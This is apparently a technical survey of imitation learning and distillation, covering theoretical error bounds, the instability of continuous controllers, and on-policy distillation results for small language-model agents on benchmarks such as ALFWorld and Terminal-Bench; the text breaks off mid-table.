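Language models usually sample their text, and a small statistical error can lose more reward when the teacher is random than when it is deterministic. Suppose that a teacher chooses between two options with equal probability and the student chooses them with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The squared Hellinger distance is only 0.00005, but if just one of the options earns a unit of reward, the expected reward differs by 0.01. For stochastic teachers the general bound is therefore of order R√(ln|Π|/n). Halving this bound takes four times as many recorded runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher. Foster and colleagues show that the 1/√n term is smaller when the teacher's random choices make little difference to the expected reward. A teacher that varies only between equally good wordings therefore takes fewer runs to imitate than one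 whose random choices affect whether its answer is right.

They tested the effect of the horizon on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For a given number of recorded runs, longer horizons did not significantly increase the student's loss. They also found no quadratic growth when the task was generating strings of correctly nested brackets. In all these tasks one network acts at every step, which is the favourable case in the table.

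Papers on distillation still cite the older bound. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) uses it to argue that a student trained on the teacher's text can drift away at a rate proportional to L²ε, where L is the length of the text. But the paper's bound is on the total variation distance between complete texts, the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any event. Under the paper's own assumption, this distance grows no faster than Lε. To see why, suppose the teacher writes the beginning of a text and the student writes the rest. Moving the handover by one token changes which model writes that token, and the text before it is still the teacher's, so the distribution of complete texts shifts by at most ε. Getting from one model to the other takes L such moves. The error can grow with L² only if the reward at stake also grows with the length.

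Models that don't write one token at a time can do much worse. A masked diffusion language model starts with blanks and may fill several at once. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a student of this kind can match its teacher perfectly on every state seen in training and still, in only two steps, generate text almost entirely unlike the real data. This could happen if the student fills blanks independently. When two blanks should read "New York" or "Los Angeles", it can have the right probabilities for each blank and still write "New Angeles".

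### When the student cannot represent the teacher

The log-loss result depends on realizability, and a compressed student usually can't reproduce its teacher exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible, since neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. Training might still find the best student available, or it might settle on a much worse one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the difference with a factor C:

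D²(trained student, teacher) ≤ C × D²(best available student, teacher) + sampling error

More runs shrink the sampling error toward zero but don't remove C. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for ordinary log loss, C can grow in proportion to the horizon.

Suppose the teacher is deterministic, its answers are 1,000 tokens long, and there are only two possible students. Student A copies the teacher perfectly except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives every correct token a probability of 0.01. Its average loss per answer is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 100, or 4.6. Student B gives every correct token a probability of 0.997, for a loss of 1,000 × (−ln 0.997), or 3.0. With enough data, training selects B because its loss is lower, but B reproduces only 5% of the teacher's answers in full, while A reproduces 99.9%. If the answers were 10 tokens long, training would still select B, but B would deviate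 from the teacher on only 3% of them.

Log loss puts no limit on the penalty for a rare but severe error. A student that gives zero probability to a token the teacher produces has infinite loss, however good it is otherwise. Rohatgi and colleagues show that developers can limit this penalty by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's when they compute the loss. This requires the teacher's probability for each recorded token, not just the text. With this change, C stays roughly proportional to H, apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on how certain the guarantee must be.

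They also prove that no objective that adds up separate losses for each step can do better than a factor proportional to H in the worst case, even with unlimited data. They call this the next-token prediction barrier, and it also applies to some interactive methods. They acknowledge a weakness in the construction behind it, which is that the best student's error is only 2⁻ᴴ. For a 20-token answer, the barrier multiplies an error of about one in a million by something proportional to 20. It therefore rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that anyone will suffer a large loss. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying in practice because it doesn't depend on such tiny errors.

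A method that compares whole runs can keep C constant. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, scores each student against every rival using a bounded function of their relative probabilities, so one bad run can't outweigh many good ones. It would choose A in the example. However, it requires solving a nested optimisation problem over pairs of students, which is impractical for large networks. Even for a simple class of models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant as H grows if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

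It is hard to say how often real students come near these worst cases. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) points out that language models trained to predict human text perform well, even though no reasonable set of models is likely to contain the process that produced the text. The theorems show that compression can bring back horizon dependence, but finding out how much a given student has requires experiments.

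### What on-policy training adds

If behavioural cloning is already optimal for a teacher that the student can represent, the advantage of on-policy training must come from somewhere else. Work from 2026 offers several explanations.

A small student may be able to earn the teacher's reward without copying all its choices. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) assume only that the student can represent the teacher's value function, which gives the expected reward for taking each action and then following the teacher. This function can be much simpler than the teacher's policy, for instance if the teacher uses a complicated rule to choose between equally good actions. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the teacher during the student's own runs and learns a policy that earns nearly as much as the teacher's. If the total reward stays fixed, the bound on the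 number of queries grows in proportion to H⁵, where H is the length of the task. They also prove that offline methods can't match this under the same assumption alone, because the data they need grows with the number of situations or the complexity of the teacher's possible policies.

The experiments used small control tasks, with a teacher network 64 units wide and progressively narrower student networks. Offline students learned from 10 recorded runs, and interactive students had 10 rounds of queries. Over 50 random seeds, OVI earned more reward than behavioural cloning, DAgger or a value-based offline method, especially when the student was much narrower than the teacher. DAgger's weaker results suggest that practising on its own mistakes is not enough for a student that still has to imitate actions it can't represent.

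Mistakes by the teacher are another possible explanation. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher that follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution instead. The student has to match the good policy, so it must do better than the teacher it observes. In the worst case, offline training needs a number of recorded runs that grows like (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 contains no noisy action, so the recordings may show almost nothing of what the good policy does late in a task. On-policy training avoids this because the student can take its best guess at every step and ask the teacher for advice there, and the noise averages out over many queries. The number of training rounds grows only polynomially with H, provided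 that either the noise is known, or the good policy is deterministic and the noise meets some further conditions.

This result is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result, because a noisy teacher is simply a stochastic one if the aim is to copy it, noise included. Offline training is so demanding only when the aim is to outperform the teacher.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small language model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out the intermediate sums. With a teacher that made no errors, most methods learned the task, and behavioural cloning was the fastest. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of error at each token and made every token after the first error random. Behavioural cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Two on-policy variants reached perfect accuracy by having the student write its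 most probable token instead of sampling.

In an experiment on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student had 270 million. All the on-policy methods clearly beat behavioural cloning, even with the ordinary teacher, which solved about 60% of the problems. Because the student was smaller and the teacher sampled its answers, this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. With the teacher's sampling temperature raised until it solved none of the problems, only one on-policy variant learned anything useful, though few developers would knowingly distil a teacher that poor.

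On-policy training can also create a horizon problem. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, analyse students that learn from several teachers, and count the student's starting model as a teacher if training keeps the student close to it. They connect off-policy training with forward KL, whose ideal student averages the teachers' probabilities for complete answers. They connect on-policy training with reverse KL, whose ideal student takes the geometric mean of those probabilities and rescales it so the results sum to 1. If one teacher gives a correct answer 0.99 and another is undecided at 0.5, averaging gives 0.745 and the geometric method gives about 0.91. But if a confident teacher gives the correct answer 0.9 and a misleading one gives it 0.0001, averaging gives 0.45 and the geometric method gives about 0.03.

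Over a long answer, the geometric method also penalises a beginning if the teachers disagree about how to continue it. Suppose the correct first token starts with the 0.91 to 0.09 advantage just calculated, but the teachers differ slightly on every later token, and each difference multiplies the correct token's weight by 0.99. If the teachers agree completely about what follows the wrong token, the wrong token becomes more probable after about 230 steps. Di and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the instability developers see in on-policy distillation on long texts. The effect is present even in the ideal student under reverse KL with conflicting teachers, so more training would not remove it. It does not arise with a single teacher that the student can represent, if nothing holds the student near its starting point.

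Controlled comparisons suggest that it's easy to overstate how much it matters whose text the student trains on. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that on-policy training can help with harder tasks, but that the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence explained much more of the variation in results. Its students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and its reasoning traces at most 2,000 tokens, so the effect could be larger on long tasks. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned off-policy training recovered the abilities of several teachers about as well as on-policy training did. Language agents, which act through tools over many steps, are a harder test and need separate evidence.

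### Altered inputs, retuning and continuous actions

All of these bounds compare the student and teacher on the original task, with the same starting situations, the same responses to each action and the same reward. They therefore guarantee little about altered inputs. Suppose a student fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million prompts in ordinary use. These failures add at most one millionth to D² and hardly change the expected reward, but an attacker who sends only prompts of that kind will make the student fail every time. A software update that changes how a tool responds can cause the same problem without an attacker, because the student may then reach situations that were rare or impossible when the teacher made its recordings.

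Nor do the bounds cover retuning, because they depend only on how a student behaves and not on its weights.

The argument for deterministic teachers also relies on the student having a good chance of choosing exactly the same action as the teacher. That is reasonable for tokens or game controller buttons, but a robot's motor commands can take any value in a range, so a student that predicts them will nearly always be slightly off.

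## Can a close copy of a stable controller be unstable?

Yes, and the instability may be hard to detect from the copy's error on the teacher's recordings. A controller is a policy for a physical system. At each step it reads the system's state, such as a robot's position and speed, and sets an action, such as a motor command. Both are continuous quantities, and stability depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies the copy's small errors.

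A system is open-loop stable if the effects of a disturbance die out when no controller responds, as with a hanging pendulum. It is closed-loop stable under a given controller if those effects die out while the controller keeps reading the state and responding. A broom balanced on a palm is stable only in the closed-loop sense, and only if the person balancing it is skilled enough.

Let x be a system's distance from its target, u the controller's action and x′ the distance one step later, with

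x′ = 1.5x + u

Without control, the distance x grows by half at every step. A teacher that sets u = −0.6x gives x′ = 0.9x, so the distance shrinks to zero, but a student that sets u = −0.45x gives x′ = 1.05x, so the distance grows. The table shows the results for both from x = 1, along with those for a student whose error is in the other direction.

| Controller | Mean squared action error over the teacher's 100 steps | Factor per step | Own distance after 100 steps |
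|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, u = −0.6x | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00003 |
| Weak student, u = −0.45x | 0.0012 | 1.05 | about 130 |
| Strong student, u = −0.75x | 0.0012 | 0.75 | almost 0 |

The weak student's action is off by 0.15 × 0.9ᵗ at step t of the teacher's run. The first ten steps account for 88% of the squared error. After that, the teacher has brought the system so close to its target that almost any controller would look right. The imitation loss also doesn't distinguish the weak student, which fails, from the strong one, which is more stable than the teacher.

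The weak student is unstable even though the teacher is stable, because it behaves like the teacher plus an extra push of 0.15x. With a constant push of 0.15, the teacher's system would settle 1.5 units from its target. But the student's extra push grows with the distance from the target and exceeds the teacher's correction, so the system keeps moving away.

This example shows how instability can go unnoticed, but here it would be easy to avoid. A student limited to rules of the form u = kx could work out the teacher's rule exactly from a single recorded step.

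### When the system and the teacher are both stable

One might expect trouble only in systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove otherwise. They use a strict definition of stability, which compares two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states z and actions w:

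‖x(t+1) − z(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x(1) − z(1)‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖u(k) − w(k)‖

The sum runs over steps k = 1 to t, with C at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, so differences in the starting state or past actions fade geometrically. If the student's own closed loop meets this condition, its extra cost in use is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total error on the teacher's runs, where L limits how sharply its action can change with the state. This multiplier does not depend on the horizon, so the damage comes from students whose own closed loop is unstable.

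The student can't easily check that, because it doesn't know how the system responds to actions the teacher never took. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings but need opposite corrections. The versions below use one choice of the proof's free parameter. The state is two numbers, x and y, and the controller adds u to x and v to y.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.875x + 0.75y + u |
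| Next y | −0.75x + v | v |
| Teacher's u | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
| Teacher's v | 0.75x | 0 |
| Next x if the student sets u = ax − 0.75y | (1.5 + a)x | (a − 0.875)x |
| Values of a that keep the student stable | −2.5 to −0.5 | −0.125 to 1.875 |

Both systems are open-loop stable, and each teacher brings its own system to zero in one step. Suppose all the recordings start with x = 0. Both teachers then set u = −0.75y and v = 0, so their recordings are identical. A student can learn the response to y from these recordings, but they don't determine a, its response to x. No value of a stabilizes both systems. Even the best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of x by about 1.19 at each step, or more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps.

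A student can destabilise a system that would settle without any control. In system A, a positive x pushes y down, and the negative y then pulls x back. The copied action −0.75y cancels that pull. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor imitation of the teacher.

Some disturbance still has to move the student away from x = 0. In the full construction, half of the runs start in another region, where the teacher follows a curved function that the student can learn only approximately. The student's small error there leaves it with a nonzero x. The teacher makes no such error, so it never demonstrates how to recover from one.

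Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that in some problems, a student's error on the teacher's runs can be as low as ε, but its expected cost in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a cap, where H is again the horizon. If ε falls as 1/n with n recorded runs, the number of runs needed to keep this bound from growing doubles with about every 14 steps added to the horizon.

The theorem covers "simple" students. A simple student's action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness in the action has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network that outputs a command is a simple student, with or without fixed Gaussian noise. The theorem applies to any training method that uses only the teacher's recordings, even if the cost function is known.

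This result does not apply to tokens, because a student can match them exactly, as the previous section's bounds require. Simchowitz and colleagues show why exact matching fails with continuous actions. Their example is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose output never changes faster than its input. From n exact samples, a student can learn the function to within an error of about 1/n, but in the worst case the student will almost never give exactly the right value at a new point. Rounding every command to a grid would make exact matches possible again, but it would also introduce an error that the system may magnify.

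These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth on Walker2d, whose simulated robot also takes continuous commands.

The result is worse for the student when the system is unstable without a controller. In some of these problems, the teacher's closed loop is stable but the student's cost grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ × ε, again up to a cap. This holds however complicated the student is, even if it has memory, abrupt changes and any kind of randomness. The proof needs a state with many dimensions (at least 43 for a 100-step task), so it doesn't cover the one-dimensional example at the start of this section.

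Simchowitz and colleagues also have a positive result. The cost of ordinary behavioural cloning grows only in proportion to H, even for open-loop unstable systems, if the teacher's runs are spread widely and smoothly enough over the possible states. The teacher must also stabilise the system, both policies must be smooth and deterministic, and the student's training error must already be small. Spread-out data help because a student that responds wrongly to small deviations in any direction can't then have a low average error.

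### Adding noise while the teacher acts

A skilled teacher rarely produces spread-out recordings, because it keeps the system where it should be. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple remedy:

1. Record some ordinary runs of the teacher.
2. In other runs, add random noise to each of the teacher's actions before the system carries it out, but record the action without the noise.
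3. Train the student on both sets together.

In the one-dimensional example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 stops the teacher from settling at zero. The weak student's mean squared error over 100 steps rises roughly 25-fold, from 0.0012 to about 0.029, which makes the same fault easier to detect. In systems with many dimensions, the noise spreads furthest in the directions that are easiest to disturb. The student's mistakes would also grow fastest in those directions, because they enter through the actions, as the noise does.

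Zhang and colleagues prove that the student's squared deviation from the teacher's path is then at most proportional to the horizon times the student's error on the mixed recordings. The system may be open-loop unstable, but the teacher's closed loop must be stable, and the system, teacher and student must all be smooth. This bound is consistent with the 2ᴴ result because the 2ᴴ result assumes that the student sees only the teacher's undisturbed runs.

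On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, recording the noisy actions ruined performance at a noise level where recording the intended actions improved it. In theory, training only on noisy runs can also cause problems, because noise that averages to zero can still shift the average path in a nonlinear system. The training data may then contain too little of the path the student is supposed to follow. Including ordinary runs corrects this, although the exact mixture made little difference on HalfCheetah once there were enough noisy runs.

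With large enough noise, the method performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that shapes the noise to the student's errors. Plain noise needs only one round of data collection, while the other two need repeated rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise. But adding noise to the actions isn't always acceptable on a real machine, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that uniform noise suits highly dexterous robots.

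### Action chunks and richer policies

In action chunking, the student reads the state, plans several actions and carries them all out before reading the state again. In an open-loop stable system, this gives errors time to fade before the student can react badly to them, although control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback.

Suppose that a system follows x′ = 0.9x + u and that the student wrongly answers a deviation x with u = 0.15x. If it reacts at every step, the factor is 1.05 and the deviation grows by 63% in ten steps. Now let it plan ten actions at once, in the belief that the deviation will shrink by a quarter per step. Its planned pushes shrink by a quarter per step too, and after ten steps the deviation is

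0.9¹⁰x + 0.15x × Σ 0.9⁹⁻ⁱ × 0.75ⁱ ≈ 0.64x

with i running from 0 to 9. The student's reaction is as wrong as before and so is its belief about the system, but the deviation now shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. If the student's plan would be stable in the system as the student imagines it, and the real system is open-loop stable, long enough chunks make the real closed loop stable. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, and the resulting error bound does not grow with the horizon.

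Chunking does harm when the system is open-loop unstable. With x′ = 1.5x + u, a deviation that appears just after the student observes the state grows 58-fold during a ten-step chunk.

The experiments fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained students on 100 runs of a difficult tool-hanging task for a simulated robot arm. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, but predicting long sequences and using only the first action did not have the same benefit. The student in this task commands positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, so the system the student controls is stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt performance there.

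A chunking student isn't "simple" in the sense of the 1.05ᴴ theorem, because its action depends on a state it read several steps ago. Simchowitz and colleagues describe other kinds of student that the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a system follows either x′ = 1.5x + u or x′ = −1.5x + u, with the sign hidden from the student. A smooth deterministic student without memory must fail in one of the two cases. A student with memory can infer the sign from one step and cancel the deviation on the next. A student without memory can toss a coin at each step between u = 1.5x and u = −1.5x. Half the time, this brings the deviation to zero, where it stays; otherwise, the deviation triples in size. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has a deviation, but in that run it is 59,049 times its original size.

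Randomness can replace a common failure with a rare but larger one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth random students without memory, errors can still grow exponentially up to a threshold, though with low probability. They also tested Diffusion Policy, a more practical random student that produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. On a system built like the one in their proof, it performed better than ordinary behavioural cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Ordinary cloning got worse in use as training went on, even as its validation loss fell. Purely random actions did better than the learned policies because the system settles by itself.

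### Matching the teacher's derivatives

If the developers can query the teacher closely enough, they can make the student copy how the teacher's action changes with the state. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, add this to the imitation loss. TaSIL is short for Taylor Series Imitation Learning, since matching more derivatives means matching more terms of the teacher's Taylor series around each recorded state. With Δ for the student's action minus the teacher's, the loss of order p is

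ℓₚ = 1/(p + 1) × Σ maxₜ ‖∂ʲΔ(xₜ)‖

where j runs from 0 to p, ∂ʲ is the j-th derivative with respect to the state, and xₜ is the state at step t of the teacher's run. With p = 0, only the actions count, as in ordinary behavioural cloning.

In the one-dimensional example, the teacher's derivative is −0.6 and the weak student's is −0.45. The difference of 0.15 is the same at every step, even after the state has almost reached zero. Its mean square is 0.0225, about 19 times the squared action error. The derivative also has a sign, so it can distinguish the weak student from the strong one.

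How many derivatives are enough depends on how robust the teacher is. Suppose that, for small d, pushes of size at most d move the teacher's closed loop off its path by at most a constant times dᵛ. A larger exponent v means a more robust teacher. In theory, matching the actions alone is enough if v is above 1, also matching the first derivative is enough if v is above 1/2, and matching the first two is enough if v is above 1/3. The match must still be accurate, and copying a less robust teacher takes more recordings. In tests on a ten-dimensional system with an adjustable v, performance began to get worse around these thresholds.

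Pfrommer and colleagues then tested the first-derivative version on simulated robots in 300-step runs. It needed fewer recordings than ordinary cloning on all the harder tasks, and it nearly matched or exceeded standard DAgger and DART without collecting any further runs. On an easy swimming task with a very robust teacher, ordinary cloning already performed nearly as well as the teacher.

TaSIL needs the teacher's derivatives, which recorded actions don't contain. Developers therefore need the teacher's network, or must query the teacher at slightly shifted states and estimate the derivatives from the differences in its actions. The estimates worked about as well as exact derivatives in the tests, but Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes three of TaSIL's four authors, later described the method's requirements as exceedingly strong. TaSIL also addresses only the unfamiliar states that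 the student's own errors lead to. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) extends it, aiming to add safety and robustness to changes in distribution.

### Reward swings between checkpoints

Even if a student can be stable, training may stop at a point where it isn't. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a teacher for Walker2d and tested saved versions of the student (checkpoints) on runs of 1,000 steps. They made imitation as easy as they could, with 1,000 recorded runs, a deterministic teacher and simulator, and a student network large enough to represent the teacher. The imitation loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the reward swung sharply, sometimes from one training update to the next.

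They also took a checkpoint that walked well and shifted its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. The imitation loss barely changed, but the reward rose and fell erratically across these small shifts. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by that loss could therefore easily pick one that falls over.

Block and colleagues trace the swings to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small random batch of data. This makes the weights jitter, which hardly affects any single action, but the feedback loop can magnify the effect over a long run. A shortage of data was not the cause, because the swings persisted when the researchers supplied fresh recordings at every update. They tried 278 changes to the training setup. Different architectures and standard regularisation did not stop the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning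 rate helped, but slowed training considerably.

The most effective change was to keep a running average of the weights, known as an exponential moving average, and use that as the student:

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × new weights

Here γ is a small number between 0 and 1. The one-dimensional system x′ = 1.5x + u shows why averaging can work. Suppose training keeps jumping between u = −0.48x and u = −0.56x. Both have a mean squared error below 0.001 on the teacher's run, but the first multiplies a deviation by 1.02 at each step and the second by 0.94. Over 1,000 steps, the first makes the deviation about 400 million times larger, while the second shrinks it almost to zero. The average, u = −0.52x, has a factor of 0.98 and is stable. If training had instead hovered around u = −0.45x, averaging would have consistently produced an unstable student.

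Averaging reduced the swings in every experimental setup and never hurt performance, although the swings were milder to begin with on some tasks, including the humanoid. In a small informal trial, Block and colleagues found that DART's noisy recordings also reduced the swings considerably.

Block and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in a language model with 270 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. They had it continue the same opening after successive updates, always choosing the most probable token. In one opening, a boy and his dog find a ball. At update 15,035 the two fight over it, and one update later they share it. Averaging the weights made training more stable and produced the model with the best predictions. But they measured how much the continuations differed, not how good they were, and the story about sharing is no worse than the one about fighting.

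## Do distilled language models and agents keep up with their teachers on long tasks?

On simulated tasks of up to a few dozen steps, small students often come close to their teachers and sometimes beat them. But several of those teachers failed at least half the tasks, so matching them was not much of an achievement. Most of the recent results come from on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts.

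### How on-policy distillation works on text

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, trace on-policy distillation for large language models to two methods from 2023: MiniLLM, which trained students with reverse KL on text they had written themselves, and GKD, the method of Agarwal and colleagues. For an agent, meaning a model that issues commands and reads the results, one training step now usually goes like this:

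1. The student attempts a batch of tasks. At each turn it reads the history so far and writes a response that ends in an action, and the environment returns an observation. The attempt ends when the task is finished or the turns run out.
2. The teacher reads the same transcripts and computes the probability q it would have given to each token the student wrote. It does not write or act.
3. For each of those tokens, the loss is ln p − ln q, where p is the student's own probability. Tokens from the environment don't count.
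4. Training makes tokens with a positive difference less likely and tokens with a negative difference more likely. The updated student then makes new attempts.

The difference in step 3, averaged over the student's choices, is the reverse KL divergence. In the earlier three-token example, the student gives "high" a probability of 0.39 and the teacher gives it 0.30, so the difference for "high" is +0.26. The difference for "unclear" is −2.30, which pushes its probability up strongly, but the student writes it only one time in a hundred. The average is 0.39 × 0.26 − 0.01 × 2.30, or 0.08, as before.

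Zhou and colleagues compare the models on the teacher's 50 most probable tokens at each position instead of only the one the student wrote. This makes the estimate less noisy, but reverse KL still pushes on each token roughly in proportion to the student's own probability for it. The teacher gives "unclear" a probability of 0.10 and the student gives it 0.01, so reverse KL pushes its raw score up by 0.01 × (2.30 + 0.08) = 0.024. Forward KL would push by 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, nearly four times as hard. If the student's probability had fallen to 0.0001, forward KL would push about 140 times as hard. Reverse KL is therefore good at removing behavior the teacher would not show, but it is slow to restore behavior the student has almost lost, which could include recovering from a mistake.

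Reading finished text takes the teacher much less computation than writing it token by token. But the student has to make new attempts at every training step, and the teacher has to stay available to score them, whereas developers can reuse recorded transcripts. When the student is an agent, its attempts take up much of the training time. In a household simulation, Zhou and colleagues needed 4.42 hours on 32 GPUs to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student for 100 steps. Shortening the attempts cut this to 1.96 hours.

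### Adding on-policy rounds to transcript training

The comparisons above, on short reasoning problems, gave mixed results. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison on longer command-line tasks.

In their system, one agent does the work, and a separate controller helps when the agent gets stuck. The controller proposes explanations for the failure, tests them, and rolls back repairs that don't help. The researchers distilled four of the controller's jobs from a large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, into a 9-billion-parameter student. The jobs were writing diagnostic commands, judging the output, relating explanations to one another, and checking the task's requirements.

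The student first trained on 723 recorded teacher responses. In three further rounds, it did the four jobs itself while the teacher answered the same requests in the background, and it then trained on the teacher's answers. This is closer to DAgger than to the scoring procedure above. It needs only the teacher's text, so the two models can come from different developers.

The table gives final scores in percent.

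| Benchmark | Teacher | Student, transcripts only | Student, with on-policy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (65 tasks) | 71.2 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (23 tasks) | 46.6 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (25 tasks) | 14.8 | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| All 113 tasks | 53.7 | 55.6 | 58.4 |

The on-policy rounds added 2.8 points overall, but the 95% intervals extend about 7 points either way, and the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 fell. The wide intervals also make the student's lead over the teacher uncertain. The experiment is evidence that a small model can take over routine parts of recovery without visible harm, even on the benchmark with the longest tasks. It doesn't test whether the student could carry out a long task alone, because the agent doing the work stayed the same and the teacher still proposed the explanations.

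### Scores beside the teacher's

Other studies distil the whole agent. The usual test environments are ALFWorld (household chores through text commands), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). *Dense Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used all three, while Zhou and colleagues used ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task whose questions can require several look-ups. Both groups used Alibaba's open Qwen models, and each proposed a modified form of on-policy distillation.

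Scores in the table are percentages, and model sizes are in billions of parameters. The last column gives the TurnOPD score in Zhou and colleagues' rows and the LENS-OPD score in Sun and colleagues' rows.

| Study and task (turn limit) | Sizes | Teacher | Student before | Ordinary on-policy | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, ALFWorld (80) | 8 → 1.7 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Zhou, ALFWorld (80) | 8 → 4 | 90.8 | 8.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
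| Zhou, search (50) | 9 → 2 | 59.0 | 36.1 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| Zhou, WebShop (30) | 8 → 1.7 | 84.5 | 25.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| Sun, ALFWorld (30) | 32 → 1.7 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 36.4 | 47.9 |
| Sun, ALFWorld (30) | 32 → 4 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 42.8 | 52.4 |
| Sun, ScienceWorld (30) | 32 → 4 | 28.7 | 13.9 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Sun, ALFWorld, unseen tasks (30) | 7 → 3 | 72.4 | 8.2 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Zhou and colleagues first trained each teacher on its task by reinforcement learning, so that the students would copy a capable model. On ALFWorld and WebShop the students nearly matched their teachers, and the larger ALFWorld student fully did. On the search task, ordinary distillation closed only about half the gap between student and teacher. Sun and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student also had a specially trained teacher. Ordinary distillation closed less than half of that student's gap, and LENS-OPD closed just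 over half. Their 4-billion-parameter student beat its much larger teacher on ALFWorld, but each model failed about half the chores.

LENS-OPD checks whether a hint helps the student before training on it. It picks the turn where the student's and teacher's probabilities differ most, and the teacher writes a one-sentence hint. From that turn, the student continues for three turns with the hint and three turns without it. If the teacher assigns a higher probability to the hinted continuation, the student learns to act that way without the hint. The method also lengthens the student's attempts as the student catches up. In a preliminary test of hints at 286 turns, 37% brought no gain by this measure, and the size of the disagreement did not reliably predict which hints would help. On ScienceWorld, a rival method called FutureBridge did better than LENS-OPD, taking the 4-billion-parameter student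 to 26.8%.

### Agreement late in a run can mislead

Zhou and colleagues also measured the reverse KL at each turn. On ALFWorld it was largest in the first turns and much smaller later on. The student may have learned the later turns well, or the text so far may have left either model little choice about the next token. To describe the second possibility, they split each model's probabilities into a part that the context forces on both models, with total weight λ, and a free part in which they can differ:

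KL(p ‖ q) ≤ (1 − λ) × KL(free part of p ‖ free part of q)

If λ is 0.9, the measured divergence is at most a tenth of the disagreement in the free part.

On ALFWorld, failed runs mostly had lower divergence than successful ones, and the difference widened with depth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that failed runs fall into loops, such as repeating an invalid action, and that both models can then easily predict the next repetition. By this measure, a student stuck in a loop can look like a faithful copy. On the search task, failed runs had higher divergence, as one would expect, but mainly in the early turns.

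This also distorts training. In one ALFWorld run, the first three turns accounted for nearly half of the total loss. Among the turns that enough attempts reached, the last third accounted for about 4% of it. TurnOPD shortens the attempts and gradually gives later turns more weight. With the smallest ALFWorld student, shortening alone barely changed the score (82.8 against 83.0), which suggests that the student learned little from late turns in ordinary training. Reweighting alone raised the score to 85.1, and combining the two raised it to 86.3. The reported spread comes from the last four checkpoints rather than from repeated training runs, so gains this small might not recur.

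### Letting the teacher take over

Many developers blame compounding error for distilled models' trouble with long tasks. They think the student's mistakes lead to situations that the teacher can't handle either, so the teacher's scores there are little better than noise. Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* by making the teacher act from those situations.

The researchers used a teacher with 9 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion that had not yet been distilled. In each student run, they found the turn where the student's written reasoning departed most from the teacher's probabilities. They kept the runs where this turn was the fifth or later, restored the environment to that point, and had the teacher continue the task from there eight separate times.

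| Environment | Situations | Student succeeded | Teacher's takeovers succeeded | Student's failures rescued by at least one takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
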